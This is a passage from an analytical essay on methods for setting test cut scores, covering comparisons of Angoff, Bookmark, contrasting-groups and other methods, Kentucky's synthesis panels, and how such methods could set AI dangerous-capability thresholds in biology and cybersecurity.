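Before the second exercise, the odds that the panel was too strict are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. If the errors are independent, a new result between 57 and 63 lowers the odds to 0.07, a probability of 7 per cent. If the errors are shared, the same result lowers the probability only from 30 to 29 per cent, so the board learns almost nothing from the second exercise.

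If the contrasting-groups method gives a result between 47 and 53, the probability that the Angoff panel was too strict rises to 72 per cent with independent errors and 45 per cent with shared ones. This assumes that the contrasting-groups method is unbiased. Suppose the board instead thinks there is a 30 per cent chance, independent of any bias in the Angoff panel, that the people who sorted the candidates were 10 points too lenient. The gap then raises the probability that at least one method is biased from 51 to 84 per cent, and each method has about a 43 per cent chance of being biased. The board can no longer claim that its cut score is precise to within a few points, but it cannot tell from the gap which result to distrust.

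The best way to isolate the effect of a method is to have the same panels use both methods. A board that wants to test its cut score needs a different design, because the panels' strictness has to vary. It should use new panelists and let them work out the details of the performance standard themselves, although any difference in the results will then be harder to explain.

Even independent agreement between methods supports reliability more than validity. It makes it more likely that another competent team would reach a similar cut score, but it is much weaker evidence that people who score above it can do the job, because competent teams can share their profession's assumptions. Shepard quotes testing specialists who reported in 1979 that expert committees using Ebel's and Nedelsky's methods often set cut scores that would have failed more than half of the candidates. All of those candidates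 had finished accredited training and supervised field work, and the specialists believed most were competent. Two such committees could have agreed closely and both been too strict.

Similar average cut scores can also hide disagreement among panel members. If half of a panel wants a cut score of 45 and the other half wants 75, the average is 60, the same as if every member wanted 60. Shepard warns that consistent averages are not evidence of consensus, and several of the early comparisons found wide differences within panels. A board that reports agreement between two methods should also report how far apart the panel members were.

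### What an outside criterion can settle

Glass had two objections to choosing between methods by checking which one better identifies people who are competent by some other measure. First, the test and the outside measure will never correspond perfectly, so every cut score misclassifies somebody, and the board must still decide which errors are worse. Second, the outside measure needs a cut score of its own. Glass argued that if its owners can justify that score, the board could use the same reasoning directly on its own test, and that otherwise the board has only adopted someone else's arbitrary choice.

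Glass suspected that most licensing boards set their pass marks according to the demand for workers. Shepard describes a case from Georgia that fits this suspicion. The state set a minimal pass mark for new teachers and, to be safe, lowered it by three standard errors of measurement. Too few teachers passed to fill the vacancies, so the state replaced that mark with one that would supply the number of teachers it wanted.

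Washington (1992), in *A Study of Judgmental Standard Setting Methods*, compared three methods against an outside criterion. Four instructors of an introductory statistics course used the Angoff, Nedelsky and Ebel methods on three 30-question multiple-choice examinations. Between 63 and 86 students took each examination, along with the criterion test, which had about 25 short written answers on the essentials. Washington counted students as competent if they scored at least 70 per cent on the criterion test, and then repeated the analysis with 80 per cent.

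Besides plain agreement, Washington used kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. All values in the table except the cut scores are averages over the three examinations.

| | Angoff | Nedelsky | Ebel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut scores out of 30 | 11.9, 10.6, 10.7 | 10.5, 9.6, 8.3 | 19.0, 19.5, 19.7 |
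| **Criterion at 70%** | | | |
| Agreement | 85% | 91% | 49% |
| Kappa | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Students wrongly passed | 7% | 7% | 1% |
| Students wrongly failed | 8% | 2% | 49% |
| **Criterion at 80%** | | | |
| Agreement | 68% | 70% | 65% |
| Kappa | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Students wrongly passed | 27% | 30% | 6% |
| Students wrongly failed | 5% | 2% | 29% |

Ebel's method has the lowest kappa of the three when the criterion is 70 per cent and the highest when it is 80 per cent. The ranking changed because Ebel's cut scores were much higher than the others and so fitted the stricter criterion better. Washington found no statistically significant difference between the methods' kappas at either level, but with three examinations, only a very consistent difference could have reached significance.

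The raw rate of agreement is even less helpful. On average, 87 per cent of the students met the 70 per cent criterion, so a rule that passed everybody would have agreed with that criterion 87 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the Angoff method did.

The reversal supports Glass's objection, though 70 per cent was the better justified of the two criterion levels. The instructors had pictured a student who would barely earn a C, and the course treated 70 per cent on the written test as equivalent to a C. If the department accepts that equivalence, the 70 per cent results are the relevant ones, and Ebel's method was far too strict for the standard the instructors had in mind. An outside criterion can therefore help a board choose between methods, provided that the board has already agreed on the criterion's cut score for reasons independent of the comparison.

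Washington's criterion was not fully independent. Teaching assistants on the course wrote it, the instructors approved it, and some of its questions resembled those on the examinations. This overlap should make all three methods look better than they would against a measure of whether students could use statistics later.

The study also shows that agreement between methods proves little. The Angoff and Nedelsky cut scores were never more than 2.4 questions apart, and the difference was not statistically significant. Yet both were low for questions with five answer options, on which blind guessing averages 6 out of 30. On the third examination, the Nedelsky cut score rounds to 8, so a student who guessed every answer would have had a 24 per cent chance of passing.

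A criterion that suits one use of a cut score may be wrong for another. Kampa, Wagner and Köller (2019), in *The standard setting process*, tested four cut scores on a science test taken by 3,641 pupils in their last year of school in one German state. The state's education ministry wanted the resulting levels to describe pupils' strengths and weaknesses and to show whether they were ready to study science at university. As the researchers expected, the levels were related to how many science lessons pupils had taken, but they were poor predictors of who planned to study science or went on to do so. Kampa and colleagues accepted the cut scores for describing pupils and rejected them for judging readiness. The rejection is cautious but not conclusive, because a pupil who is ready to study science may prefer another subject.

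Kane suggests using outside evidence to find limits for a cut score instead of a single value. He compares this to choosing the dose of a drug. The drug does little below one dose, and above a higher dose, taking more adds little benefit or starts to do harm. Experiments can locate both limits fairly well, and a committee then chooses a dose between them. The choice is partly arbitrary, but only within that range. The method works best when the test has a definite purpose. For a job that involves lifting, the heaviest object sets a lower limit on the strength required. A school-leaving test in mathematics has no obvious limit, because people disagree about what the mathematics is for.

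We learn more from Washington's third examination by applying Kane's approach than by asking which method is better. Nearly a quarter of blind guessers would pass with Nedelsky's cut score of 8, so it is too low. Ebel's cut score of 20 is too high for a C, because 50 of the 62 students who had met the C-level criterion scored below it. The instructors would still have to choose a score between 8 and 20.

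## Settling on one cut score when the methods differ

In his 1989 review of the comparisons, Jaeger concluded that because the choice of method matters so much, it is prudent to use several and consider all the results, "together with extra-statistical factors", before setting a cut score. Linn quoted this advice in 2003 and found it just as sound then. Shepard had already recommended using more than one method for some purposes, because each has limits that another can make up for.

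The advice does not specify what the school district from the first section should do with results of 30, 34 and 48 per cent. The district could average them, weight them, ask a second panel to review all three, or give its policymakers a range. It could also have avoided the problem by using only one method.

### Several methods or one good one

Gregory Cizek and Michael Bunch preferred using one method to using several. According to Davis-Becker and Buckendahl, Cizek and Bunch complained in their 2007 guide to standard setting that there is little research on how to interpret results from several methods. They thought that each testing situation probably has a best method, and that organisers should concentrate on finding and using it. In 2004, Cizek, Bunch and Koons had doubted that comparing methods can show whether a cut score is accurate. In *Epilogue*, their closing comment on reviews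 of four methods, Rogers and Ricker (2006) also leave the choice of the best procedure to those in charge.

Using a single method also takes less time. Zieky and Perie calculate that panels for reading and mathematics in six grades would take 312 days of panel members' time and 96 days of staff time. A second method with new panels would roughly double both figures.

A board with money for two panels has to decide whether the second should repeat the first panel's method or use a different one. If the board wants a result that would hold for any reasonable method, the spread between methods counts as error. In the notation of the section on design, the variance of the average is σ²(M) + [σ²(P) + σ²(R)]/2 if both panels use the same method, and [σ²(M) + σ²(P) + σ²(R)]/2 if they use different ones. With the rough variances from the study by Burr and colleagues, the standard error is 9.7 points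 for one method and 7.7 for two. With those from the Malaysian study, it is 7.3 and 6.9. On this calculation, using two methods never gives a larger standard error than using one, and it helps most when methods differ a lot.

The calculation assumes that the board has no reason to prefer either method. If the board knows one is clearly better, the second panel should repeat that method. Jaeger's disagreement with Cizek and Bunch is therefore partly about whether anyone can identify the best method in advance.

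Kaftandjieva (2010), in *Methods for Setting Cut Scores in Criterion-referenced Achievement Tests*, compared six methods for language tests on six criteria of quality. She chose the Compound Cumulative method, which she had helped to develop and which had the smallest standard error. A small standard error means that similar panels would probably reach nearly the same cut score, but it doesn't show that the cut score suits the decision.

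### Averages and weights

The simplest way to combine results is a plain average. If each of *k* methods has an error with standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two methods have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k].

If each method's error has a standard deviation of 8 points, the average of three methods has a standard error of 4.6 points when the errors are independent and 6.5 when they correlate at 0.5. With that correlation, adding more methods would help little, because even an unlimited number would leave a standard error of 5.7 points, the same as two independent methods.

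Errors correlate when the same people use every method. The correlation is the panel variance divided by the total, which the variances in the section on design put at roughly 0.2 for Burr and colleagues and 0.7 for the Malaysian study. If three methods each have a σ of 8, their average has an error of about 5.5 points at the lower correlation and 7 at the higher. A board that plans to average should therefore use separate panels if it can. Separate panels will not remove an error that all of them share, such as one caused by a badly written performance standard.

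An average also gives a poor method as much influence as a good one. Suppose two methods have independent errors, with standard errors of 4 and 8 points. Their plain average has a standard error of 4.5, so the board would do better to use the first method alone. Averaging two independent results gives a smaller error than the better one alone only if the worse one's error is less than √3 (about 1.7) times as large. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the limit drops to 1.3. Cizek and Bunch's advice is sound whenever the ratio of the methods' errors exceeds the limit.

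Including the second method can still reduce the error if the two cut scores are weighted. When the errors are independent, the best weights are inversely proportional to their variances. Here that means weights of four to one, which reduce the error to 3.6 points. However, a board seldom knows the full error of either method. Weights based on the spread within each panel would miss part of that error and would favor a panel whose members had talked each other into agreement.

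A median gives some protection against a single extreme result. In the study by Hughes and colleagues, the first three methods averaged 54.0 per cent, and adding the Essential Content method's 73.2 raises the average to 58.8 but the median only from 54.2 to 54.8. But a median reduces chance error less than an average does. For three methods with σ of 8 and independent, normally distributed errors, the standard error is about 5.4 points for the median and 4.6 for the average.

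Kurt Geisinger and Carina McCormick (2010) suggest that decision makers combine divergent results after the panels have finished, "perhaps with a predetermined weighting system". Davis-Becker and Buckendahl object that predetermined weights require the organisers to know how valid each result will be before they collect any data. The objection holds if the weights are fixed numbers, because one panel may turn out to have misunderstood its task, and giving its result a weight of one half would then be hard to defend.

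Choosing the weights afterwards is riskier, because whoever chooses them can see who would pass. A compromise is to fix the rule in advance and calculate the weights from the data. For example, the organisers could commit to equal weights and to excluding any method whose panel members fail a check on their training. If they want unequal weights, they could state in advance how they will estimate the errors. This keeps most of the protection that Geisinger and McCormick wanted, while allowing for exercises that don't go to plan.

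### Weighing the evidence for each method

Davis-Becker and Buckendahl propose judging each method by how well it went. They collected 15 criteria from earlier writers. Ten concern procedure, such as whether the panel was qualified and could revise its judgements, and three concern internal consistency. The last two concern whether the performance standard fits other documented expectations and whether the cut score would classify people reasonably. Davis-Becker and Buckendahl apply the list to two cases adapted from real programmes.

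The first is the school district, whose mathematics test has three cut scores dividing pupils into four levels. The district used a shortened form of Hofstee's method, in which panel members gave only the percentage of pupils they thought belonged at each level. The table shows the results of simple rules alongside Davis-Becker and Buckendahl's advice.

| Cut score for | Shortened Hofstee | Yes/no Angoff | Contrasting groups | Plain average | Median | Davis-Becker and Buckendahl's advice |
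|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | 30% | 34% | 48% | 37.3% | 34% | Middle of 34 to 48, or 41% |
| Level 3 | 62% | 66% | 63% | 63.7% | 63% | 63 to 66% |
| Level 4 | 85% | 95% | 77% | 85.7% | 85% | Middle of 77 to 95, or 86% |

The choice of cut score matters most at the top. The Hofstee cut score would put 30 per cent of pupils at level 4, the Angoff 8 per cent and the contrasting-groups 42 per cent. The shares below level 2 would be 0, 2 and 12 per cent respectively.

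Davis-Becker and Buckendahl gave the Hofstee result little weight, for good reasons. The panel had less training for that method and could not revise its answers, and the result put nobody at level 1, which seemed unrealistic. Yet their recommended cut score for level 4 is within half a point of the plain average that includes the Hofstee result, and within one point of the Hofstee result itself. Their criteria made a noticeable difference only at level 2, where they raised the cut score by about 4 points.

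Angoff's method met all 14 criteria that applied to it, while contrasting groups met 12 of 14, so a board that only counted the criteria met would adopt the Angoff cut scores, including 95 per cent for level 4. Davis-Becker and Buckendahl instead chose the middle of the range because they suspected an error in each method. The yes/no ratings probably pushed the highest Angoff cut score up and the lowest one down. Teachers using contrasting groups had probably placed some level 2 pupils in level 1 and some level 3 pupils in level 4.

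This reasoning is persuasive about the direction of each error, and therefore about the range. But it doesn't estimate how large the errors are, so it gives no reason to prefer the exact middle. If the Angoff error was twice as large as the other error, the level 4 cut score should be 83 per cent.

Some of the criteria also favour certain methods. Contrasting groups lost two points because the teachers received no data and had no second round. But teachers who sort their pupils are not supposed to see the scores, since their judgements would then depend on the test, so a "no" on the data criterion can mean that the organisers ran the exercise properly. The worry that teachers might have lowered the level 2 cut score because the results would reflect on them appears only as a comment, beside a criterion on which all three methods received a "yes".

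The second case is a national licensing examination. Forty educators and practitioners, split into two panels, used a yes/no Angoff method and a modified Bookmark method, with each panel using them in a different order. Both panels saw the likely pass rates and the difficulty of the questions before making their final ratings. The Angoff cut score was 59 per cent and the Bookmark cut score was 55 per cent. Although the scores differ by only four points, 25 per cent of candidates would fail under the Angoff score and 13 per cent under the Bookmark score.

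The Angoff method again met every criterion that applied. The Bookmark method failed one procedural criterion and possibly a second, because the questions gave partial credit and the organisers had not used the usual statistical model to order them. It also failed the last criterion, because its results fitted past pass rates and the training institutions' ratings of candidates less well than Angoff's did. Davis-Becker and Buckendahl still found strong evidence for both methods, but they recommended more emphasis on the Angoff result because of its better fit.

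If the institutions' ratings are good enough to choose between two methods, the board could also use them to set a third cut score directly, by comparing the rated candidates' scores in an examinee-centred method. Past pass rates are weaker evidence, because if the old cut score was too strict, checking new methods against those rates would carry the mistake forward.

"More emphasis" also leaves the board a good deal of freedom. Equal weights would give a cut score of 57 per cent, a two-to-one weighting in favour of Angoff would give 57.7, and full weight on Angoff would give 59. If the failure rate rises evenly between the two methods' cut scores, those choices would fail about 19, 21 and 25 per cent of candidates. Among 10,000 candidates, about 600 more would fail with full weight on Angoff than with equal weights.

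The 15 criteria are therefore better at ruling out a method than at choosing between two competently run ones. Davis-Becker and Buckendahl say that the criteria are not equally important, and that an unqualified panel ruins a result in a way that a missing questionnaire does not. They do not provide weights, and it is hard to see how any one set could suit every test. An organiser can limit the influence of preference by asking someone who has not seen the cut scores to rate the procedures. Whether the classifications look reasonable would be judged afterwards and counted separately.

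### Kentucky's second panels

Kentucky introduced a new set of school tests in 2000 and followed Jaeger's advice on a large scale. The 18 tests covered six subjects in elementary, middle and high school. Each sorted pupils into four levels called novice, apprentice, proficient and distinguished. Donald Ross Green, Scott Trimble and Daniel Lewis described the exercise in 2003, and Linn tabulates its results.

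The state first used three methods: Bookmark, contrasting groups and Jaeger-Mills. In Jaeger-Mills, panel members judge pupils' answers to the whole test. Teacher committees called synthesis panels then considered all three results for each test and recommended cut scores to the state board. *Test Dilemma* (Hoff, 2001) reports that 1,650 teachers took part in setting the new standards.

These are the percentages of pupils who would be proficient or better:

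| Test | Bookmark | Jaeger-Mills | Contrasting groups | Synthesis panel | Nearest method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Elementary school** | | | | | |
| Reading | 56.5 | 15.3 | 29.4 | 57.2 | Bookmark |
| Mathematics | 35.2 | 20.7 | 19.5 | 31.2 | Bookmark |
| Science | 35.4 | 4.7 | 24.5 | 35.9 | Bookmark |
| Social studies | 48.4 | 4.5 | 27.2 | 39.8 | Bookmark |
| Arts and humanities | 15.3 | 11.0 | 24.8 | 13.3 | Bookmark |
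| Practical living | 44.8 | 16.4 | 24.7 | 45.4 | Bookmark |
| **Middle school** | | | | | |
| Reading | 61.0 | 10.5 | 22.7 | 51.0 | Bookmark |
| Mathematics | 19.8 | 17.7 | 25.9 | 25.2 | Contrasting groups |
| Science | 50.6 | 10.4 | 23.7 | 27.3 | Contrasting groups |
| Social studies | 28.6 | 12.8 | 22.8 | 28.3 | Bookmark |
| Arts and humanities | 41.6 | 14.6 | 23.9 | 35.9 | Bookmark |
| Practical living | 40.6 | 16.2 | 30.9 | 35.3 | Contrasting groups |
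| **High school** | | | | | |
| Reading | 27.1 | 12.0 | 26.3 | 27.5 | Bookmark |
| Mathematics | 10.9 | 10.9 | 25.9 | 26.3 | Contrasting groups |
| Science | 19.0 | 2.6 | 30.9 | 27.3 | Contrasting groups |
| Social studies | 22.5 | 14.4 | 24.0 | 24.0 | Contrasting groups |
| Arts and humanities | 21.0 | 11.0 | 24.5 | 19.5 | Bookmark |
| Practical living | 47.8 | 17.5 | 33.5 | 48.4 | Bookmark |

Linn proposes treating the spread between methods as error. The standard error of a single method's result then ranges from 4.3 percentage points for middle school mathematics to 26.4 for middle school reading. He states an average of 10.82 for the 18 tests, but the figures in his tables average 12.9.

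The synthesis panels recommended cut scores closest to the Bookmark result on 12 tests, to the contrasting-groups result on six, and to the Jaeger-Mills result on none. Leniency explains this pattern better than a preference for the Bookmark method does, because on 14 of the 18 tests the panel's recommendation was closest to whichever method would have classed the most pupils as proficient. On six tests, the recommendation was more lenient than all three methods, by less than a percentage point.

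A plain average of the three methods would have classed far fewer pupils as proficient than the synthesis panels did. Across all the tests, an average of 34.8 per cent of pupils were proficient under the Bookmark method, 25.8 per cent under contrasting groups and 12.4 per cent under Jaeger-Mills. The average of the three is 24.3 per cent, compared with 33.3 per cent for the synthesis panels.

The panels had grounds for discounting Jaeger-Mills. Under its cut scores, only 4.5 per cent of elementary pupils were proficient in social studies and only 2.6 per cent of high school pupils were proficient in science, which a teacher could reasonably doubt. But the other two methods alone still give an average of only 30.3 per cent proficient. The teachers may have had good reasons to accept a higher percentage on particular tests. The state's goal that every pupil should reach proficiency by 2014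 may also have influenced them, since a lenient cut score would bring their own schools closer to it.

Linn calls Kentucky's use of synthesis panels an excellent example of Jaeger's advice in practice. The panels had an advantage over a formula because people who knew the subject could examine an odd result and ask what had caused it. But the members of a synthesis panel can also be strict or lenient, and with only one panel per test, Kentucky could not tell how far another panel would have moved the cut score. Running two independent synthesis panels on each of even four or five tests would have given an estimate. Before the panels saw the percentages of proficient pupils, Kentucky could also have had them record their reasons for passing over any method.

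According to Hoff, members of the state board wanted to know why the recommendations produced different results from the previous tests. In elementary school, the share of pupils ranked as proficient in reading would rise from 31 per cent in 1998 to 52 per cent, while in high school it would fall from 26 to 21 per cent. (The new figures are lower than Linn's, perhaps because they leave out pupils ranked as distinguished.) The board's chair, Helen Mountjoy, said members had to understand the differences before they adopted anything.

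John Poggio, who had led the Kansas comparison and now advised Kentucky, answered that the old levels had been wrong and that the new process was much more thorough. The process was certainly more thorough, but that does not establish that the old reading level was too strict, because two of the three new methods put fewer than 30 per cent of elementary pupils at proficient or above. Someone who trusted the contrasting-groups result would have concluded that the old level was about right.

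### Giving the decision makers a range

In Kentucky, as in most programmes, the panels advised and the board made the final decision. Foley and Owens (2020), in *Integrating Policymakers into the Standard Setting Process*, point out that the board still has the final say even if it always adopts the panel's average, because adopting that rule was a policy decision for which the board remains responsible. They recommend deciding in advance who will approve each step, including the "defensible cut score range" and the final cut score within it.

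When two sound methods disagree, giving the board a range is more honest than giving it a single number, but only if the board can see what each choice would do. In one of Foley and Owens's examples, the chosen cut score is 38 and the band of two standard errors either side runs from 35 to 41. The pass rate is 72 per cent at the bottom of the band, 59 per cent at 38 and 41 per cent at the top. A board given only the range would probably underestimate how much its choice affects the pass rate. Davis-Becker and Buckendahl have found that policymakers who do not understand the results rely on intuition, for example by choosing a cut score near 70 per cent or a pass rate that feels right.

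Showing a board the pass rates also lets it choose a cut score to control how many people pass. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published by three American professional associations in 2014, say that the passing level for a licence "should not be adjusted to control the number or proportion of persons passing". Geisinger and McCormick, however, hold that decision makers have a right and a responsibility to consider more than the panel's recommendation. These positions are compatible if the board moves the cut score because of the harm wrong decisions would do, not because the profession wants fewer or more members. In practice, a board can defend the same change on either ground. Korte (1987), in *A Comparison of Four Methods for Setting C min. and C max*, describes how boards typically adjusted a cut score until the failure rate looked acceptable, and warns that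 this can become capricious. He therefore favoured Hofstee's compromise, in which the acceptable failure rates are written down before the cut score is set.

A board can do something similar with a range by deciding beforehand whether it is worse to set the cut score too low or too high. Suppose it thinks the right cut score is equally likely to be anywhere in the range, and that each point too low does *k* times as much harm as each point too high. The expected harm is then lowest at a fraction k/(k + 1) of the way from the bottom of the range to the top, which is the midpoint only when *k* is 1.

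For the licensing examination, with a range of 55 to 59 per cent, a *k* of 2 gives a cut score of 57.7 per cent and a *k* of 3 gives 58. The range for the district's level 2 is 34 to 48 per cent. A school that would rather give extra help to a pupil who does not need it than miss one who does might also choose a *k* of 2, which gives a cut score of 43 per cent instead of 41. The board still has to choose *k* by judgement, and Glass would have called the choice arbitrary. But members can argue about the relative harm of the two mistakes before they know which candidates each value of *k* would fail.

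## Setting an AI capability threshold by more than one method

No developer or regulator appears to have set an AI capability threshold by two formal standard-setting methods, or even by Angoff's method alone. Researchers have tried language models as judges in Angoff's method, but for a medical education exam. OpenAI and Anthropic publish enough to show how they turn a written description of danger into a score or a verdict. In several cases, a second procedure points to a different answer.

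### A biological threshold with four test scores

OpenAI's policy sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. The performance standard for High in biology, which contains no number, is that a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, uses a hypothesis to turn the threshold's wording into numbers. OpenAI supposes that one of the main obstacles for a novice is a lack of hands-on laboratory skill, especially unwritten know-how and the ability to work out why a procedure failed. It therefore gives the model four written tests of such knowledge and sets an "indicative threshold" on each based on experts' results.

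| Test | Questions | Source of the line | Line | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | About the 80th percentile of 36 virologists | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA | 108 | 80th percentile of 19 scientists | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | Experts' most common answers | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 80th percentile of 12 scientists | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

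OpenAI counts three of the four lines as crossed and, as a precaution, treats Astra as High. It says laboratory trials may later change this conclusion.

The third crossing depends on how OpenAI scores refusals. The company trains its models to decline some questions about dangerous biology, so it counts refusals as correct answers to get an upper bound. On the tacit-knowledge test, the two scores correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals out of 60. Astra was right on 38 of the 44 questions it answered, or 86 per cent. Had it done as well on the other 16, it would have scored above the 80 per cent line, so OpenAI's reading is probably right unless the refused questions were much harder.

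The lines themselves are less well supported. With 12 scientists, the 80th percentile depends mostly on the third- and fourth-best scores. The lines are also based on how well experts do, although the threshold concerns what novices could do with help. OpenAI's rule is closer to the reference-group method that the National Board of Medical Examiners used than to any method that starts from a borderline candidate.

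Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders oversees the policy and recommends what safeguards a model needs. According to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, this group reviewed both models' test results and determined that neither reached the High threshold. The company that builds the model thus also writes the standard, chooses the tests, sets the thresholds and judges the results, whereas a licensing board does not employ the candidates it tests.

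### A cyber threshold with a verdict

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them. The second is that it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

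OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, reports that the company could not rule out this level for Astra, based on test results and expert assessments. By 1 September it had decided that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of developing attacks from known flaws. Because some of that material might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra did far better on it than the previous model. In expert-led assessments, Astra also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

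OpenAI gives no score in that account that would have settled in advance whether the model met the threshold. A perfect score on known flaws could not have settled it, because the threshold concerns unknown ones. The expert assessments match the threshold's wording much more closely, but somebody still had to decide that success against a browser and an operating system shows an ability to attack "many" systems. Another group of experts could have required success against ten systems and reached a different verdict from the same results.

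Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, argue that experts should be able to agree from the results whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that any disagreements are better had while designing the test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, has a similar aim. For full credit, a developer must state which scores would indicate that a dangerous capability is present or absent, why, and whether it chose those ranges before or after running the test. A cyber threshold could meet the same standard if the developer stated in advance which systems it would test and how many successes would count as "many".

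According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex*, the company also treated an earlier model as High in cybersecurity without definitive evidence, because it could not rule that level out. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* gives a similar reason for treating that product as High in biology. So in practice, safeguards can start at a lower level of ability than the written threshold describes. Anyone comparing two methods has to know which of these two levels each panel is trying to locate.

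### Experts estimate task by task

To apply Angoff's method to AI, a panel would imagine a borderline model, one that only just poses the risk, instead of a borderline candidate. For OpenAI's High level in biology, that is a model whose help is barely enough to make a meaningful difference to a novice. The panel would rate the 156 TroubleshootingBench questions for this model the same way it would rate test questions for a borderline candidate.

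The method needs a written description of the borderline model and panel members who know the tasks and where novices get stuck. Like any test-centred method, it can be used before any dangerous model exists.

Its weak point is that panelists have to imagine a borderline model. The teachers in Impara and Plake's study had trouble predicting how their own borderline pupils would do on a science test, and nobody on an AI panel has seen a borderline model. Models also fail in ways that people do not. *Position* (Jo and Wilson, 2026) reviews evidence that a model's answers shift with small changes in a question's wording, with distracting details and with formatting. An experienced supervisor can guess which problems a weak nurse will get wrong, but a panelist who assumes that a model will fail the questions people find hard may be badly mistaken.

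OpenAI has come nearest to this method with its Critical level in biology. It set preliminary thresholds for three new tests, in which a model predicts the results of unpublished laboratory experiments, after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. OpenAI says the thresholds were difficult to set. On two of the tests, the thresholds are 0.60 and 0.75, and Astra's best results were 0.40 and 0.45. On the third, where a lower score is better, the threshold is 9.40 and Astra's best result was 12.58.

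These lines apply to the test as a whole. OpenAI does not publish the spread of the 14 answers, so outsiders cannot tell how different the lines might have been with another 14 experts. It would take little effort to ask half of such a group for a single number and the other half for an estimate for each task. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for an AI capability threshold.

The AI security company Irregular describes a procedure similar to the Bookmark method in *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*. The evaluator plots a model's success rate against task difficulty and reports the difficulty at which the curve crosses a preset rate, such as 0.10. This rate corresponds to Bookmark's response probability. Under the Rasch model, a rate of 0.10 puts the reported level 2.2 logits above the AI model's ability, and Bookmark's usual 0.67 puts it 0.7 logits below.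 Switching from one rate to the other therefore moves the reported level by 2.9 logits, about twice the effect of going from 0.50 to 0.80 in the literacy experiment.

A low success rate makes sense when an attacker can check each result and try again. If attempts are independent and each has a 10 per cent chance of success, 22 attempts give a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. If each failed attempt takes weeks of laboratory work, a higher rate would be more appropriate. The panel should choose the rate when it describes the borderline model. Otherwise, two panels may use different rates without noticing.

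### Groups sorted on other grounds

One counterpart of the contrasting-groups method gives the test to novices and experts and draws a line between their scores. The virology troubleshooting test already has results for both. The 36 virologists averaged 22.1 per cent. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a controlled study of novices with and without language models, those limited to ordinary internet access averaged 5.1 per cent. If the two studies are comparable, at least three rules are available:

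| Rule | Line |
|---|---|
| Midpoint between the novices' and virologists' averages | 13.6% |
| Virologists' average | 22.1% |
| About the 80th percentile of the virologists | 31% |

OpenAI uses the highest of these lines. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 uses the virologists' average as its "benchmark of notable capability". Both companies start from the same experts' scores, but OpenAI's line is 1.4 times Anthropic's, close to the median ratio of about 1.5 that Jaeger found between methods in educational testing. Novices with a language model averaged 27.7 per cent, which is between the two lines.

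The choice of method makes no difference for current models on this test, because Astra scored 55.8 per cent and Mythos 5.1 scored 58 per cent, both above all three cut scores. Disagreement between methods affects a decision only when a model scores between the lowest and highest cut scores.

A more serious problem is that the line is set using groups of people but has to classify models. A virologist who scores 31 per cent also has manual skill and years of experience that the test does not measure. A model with the same score may have neither, so the line could be too low for models even if it separates novices from experts perfectly.

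Sorting models would avoid this problem. Researchers would run a controlled trial of each model, label the model by whether it helped people, and find the test score above which helpful models outnumber the others. This requires many trials, and very few exist. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), which covers seven developers, lists one such trial for Anthropic and none for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. In Anthropic's trial, two groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan. One group had basic internet resources, and the other could also use a Claude model without safeguards. An outside firm graded the plans.

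A trial with groups of that size can miss a large effect. If each person either succeeded or failed, and 3 of 10 succeeded without the model and 7 of 10 with it, the difference would not be statistically significant (p = 0.18). Detailed grades carry more information than success or failure, but a small trial that finds no effect is still weak evidence that a model is unhelpful.

With few models, the line would also be imprecise. Suppose two models that did not help people scored 20 and 35 on a test, and one that did help scored 60. Any line from 36 to 60 would separate the one that helped from the two that did not. Because newer models tend to be better at most things, a line on almost any other test would also separate them, as would a line based on release date.

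Researchers also cannot sort models by the developers' own labels. There is no agreed set of dangerous models, and a label such as High rests partly on the test scores that the comparison is supposed to check.

### Working back from a tolerable risk

Another approach is to start from the amount of harm that society would accept and work out how capable a model could be without causing more than that. Hofstee's method is the most similar one in testing, because it also takes the consequences of a cut score into account.

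Suppose *N* people a year attempt some attack, each with a probability *p* of succeeding without AI, and the tolerable number of successes is *T* a year. Suppose also that a model's help doubles the chance of success for every *d* points it scores on a test. The line is then

s = d × log₂(T / Np).

With 100 attempts a year, each with a 1 in 40,000 chance of success, the expected number of successes without AI is 0.0025 a year. If the tolerable number is 0.01, a model may multiply the risk by at most four, which is two doublings. At *d* = 20 points per doubling, the threshold is 40 out of 100.

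All of these figures are invented, and real ones would be very hard to get. Changing any one of *T*, *N* or *p* by a factor of ten moves the line by 66 points. The link between score and help is probably the weakest part, because estimating *d* requires controlled trials, which researchers mostly lack.

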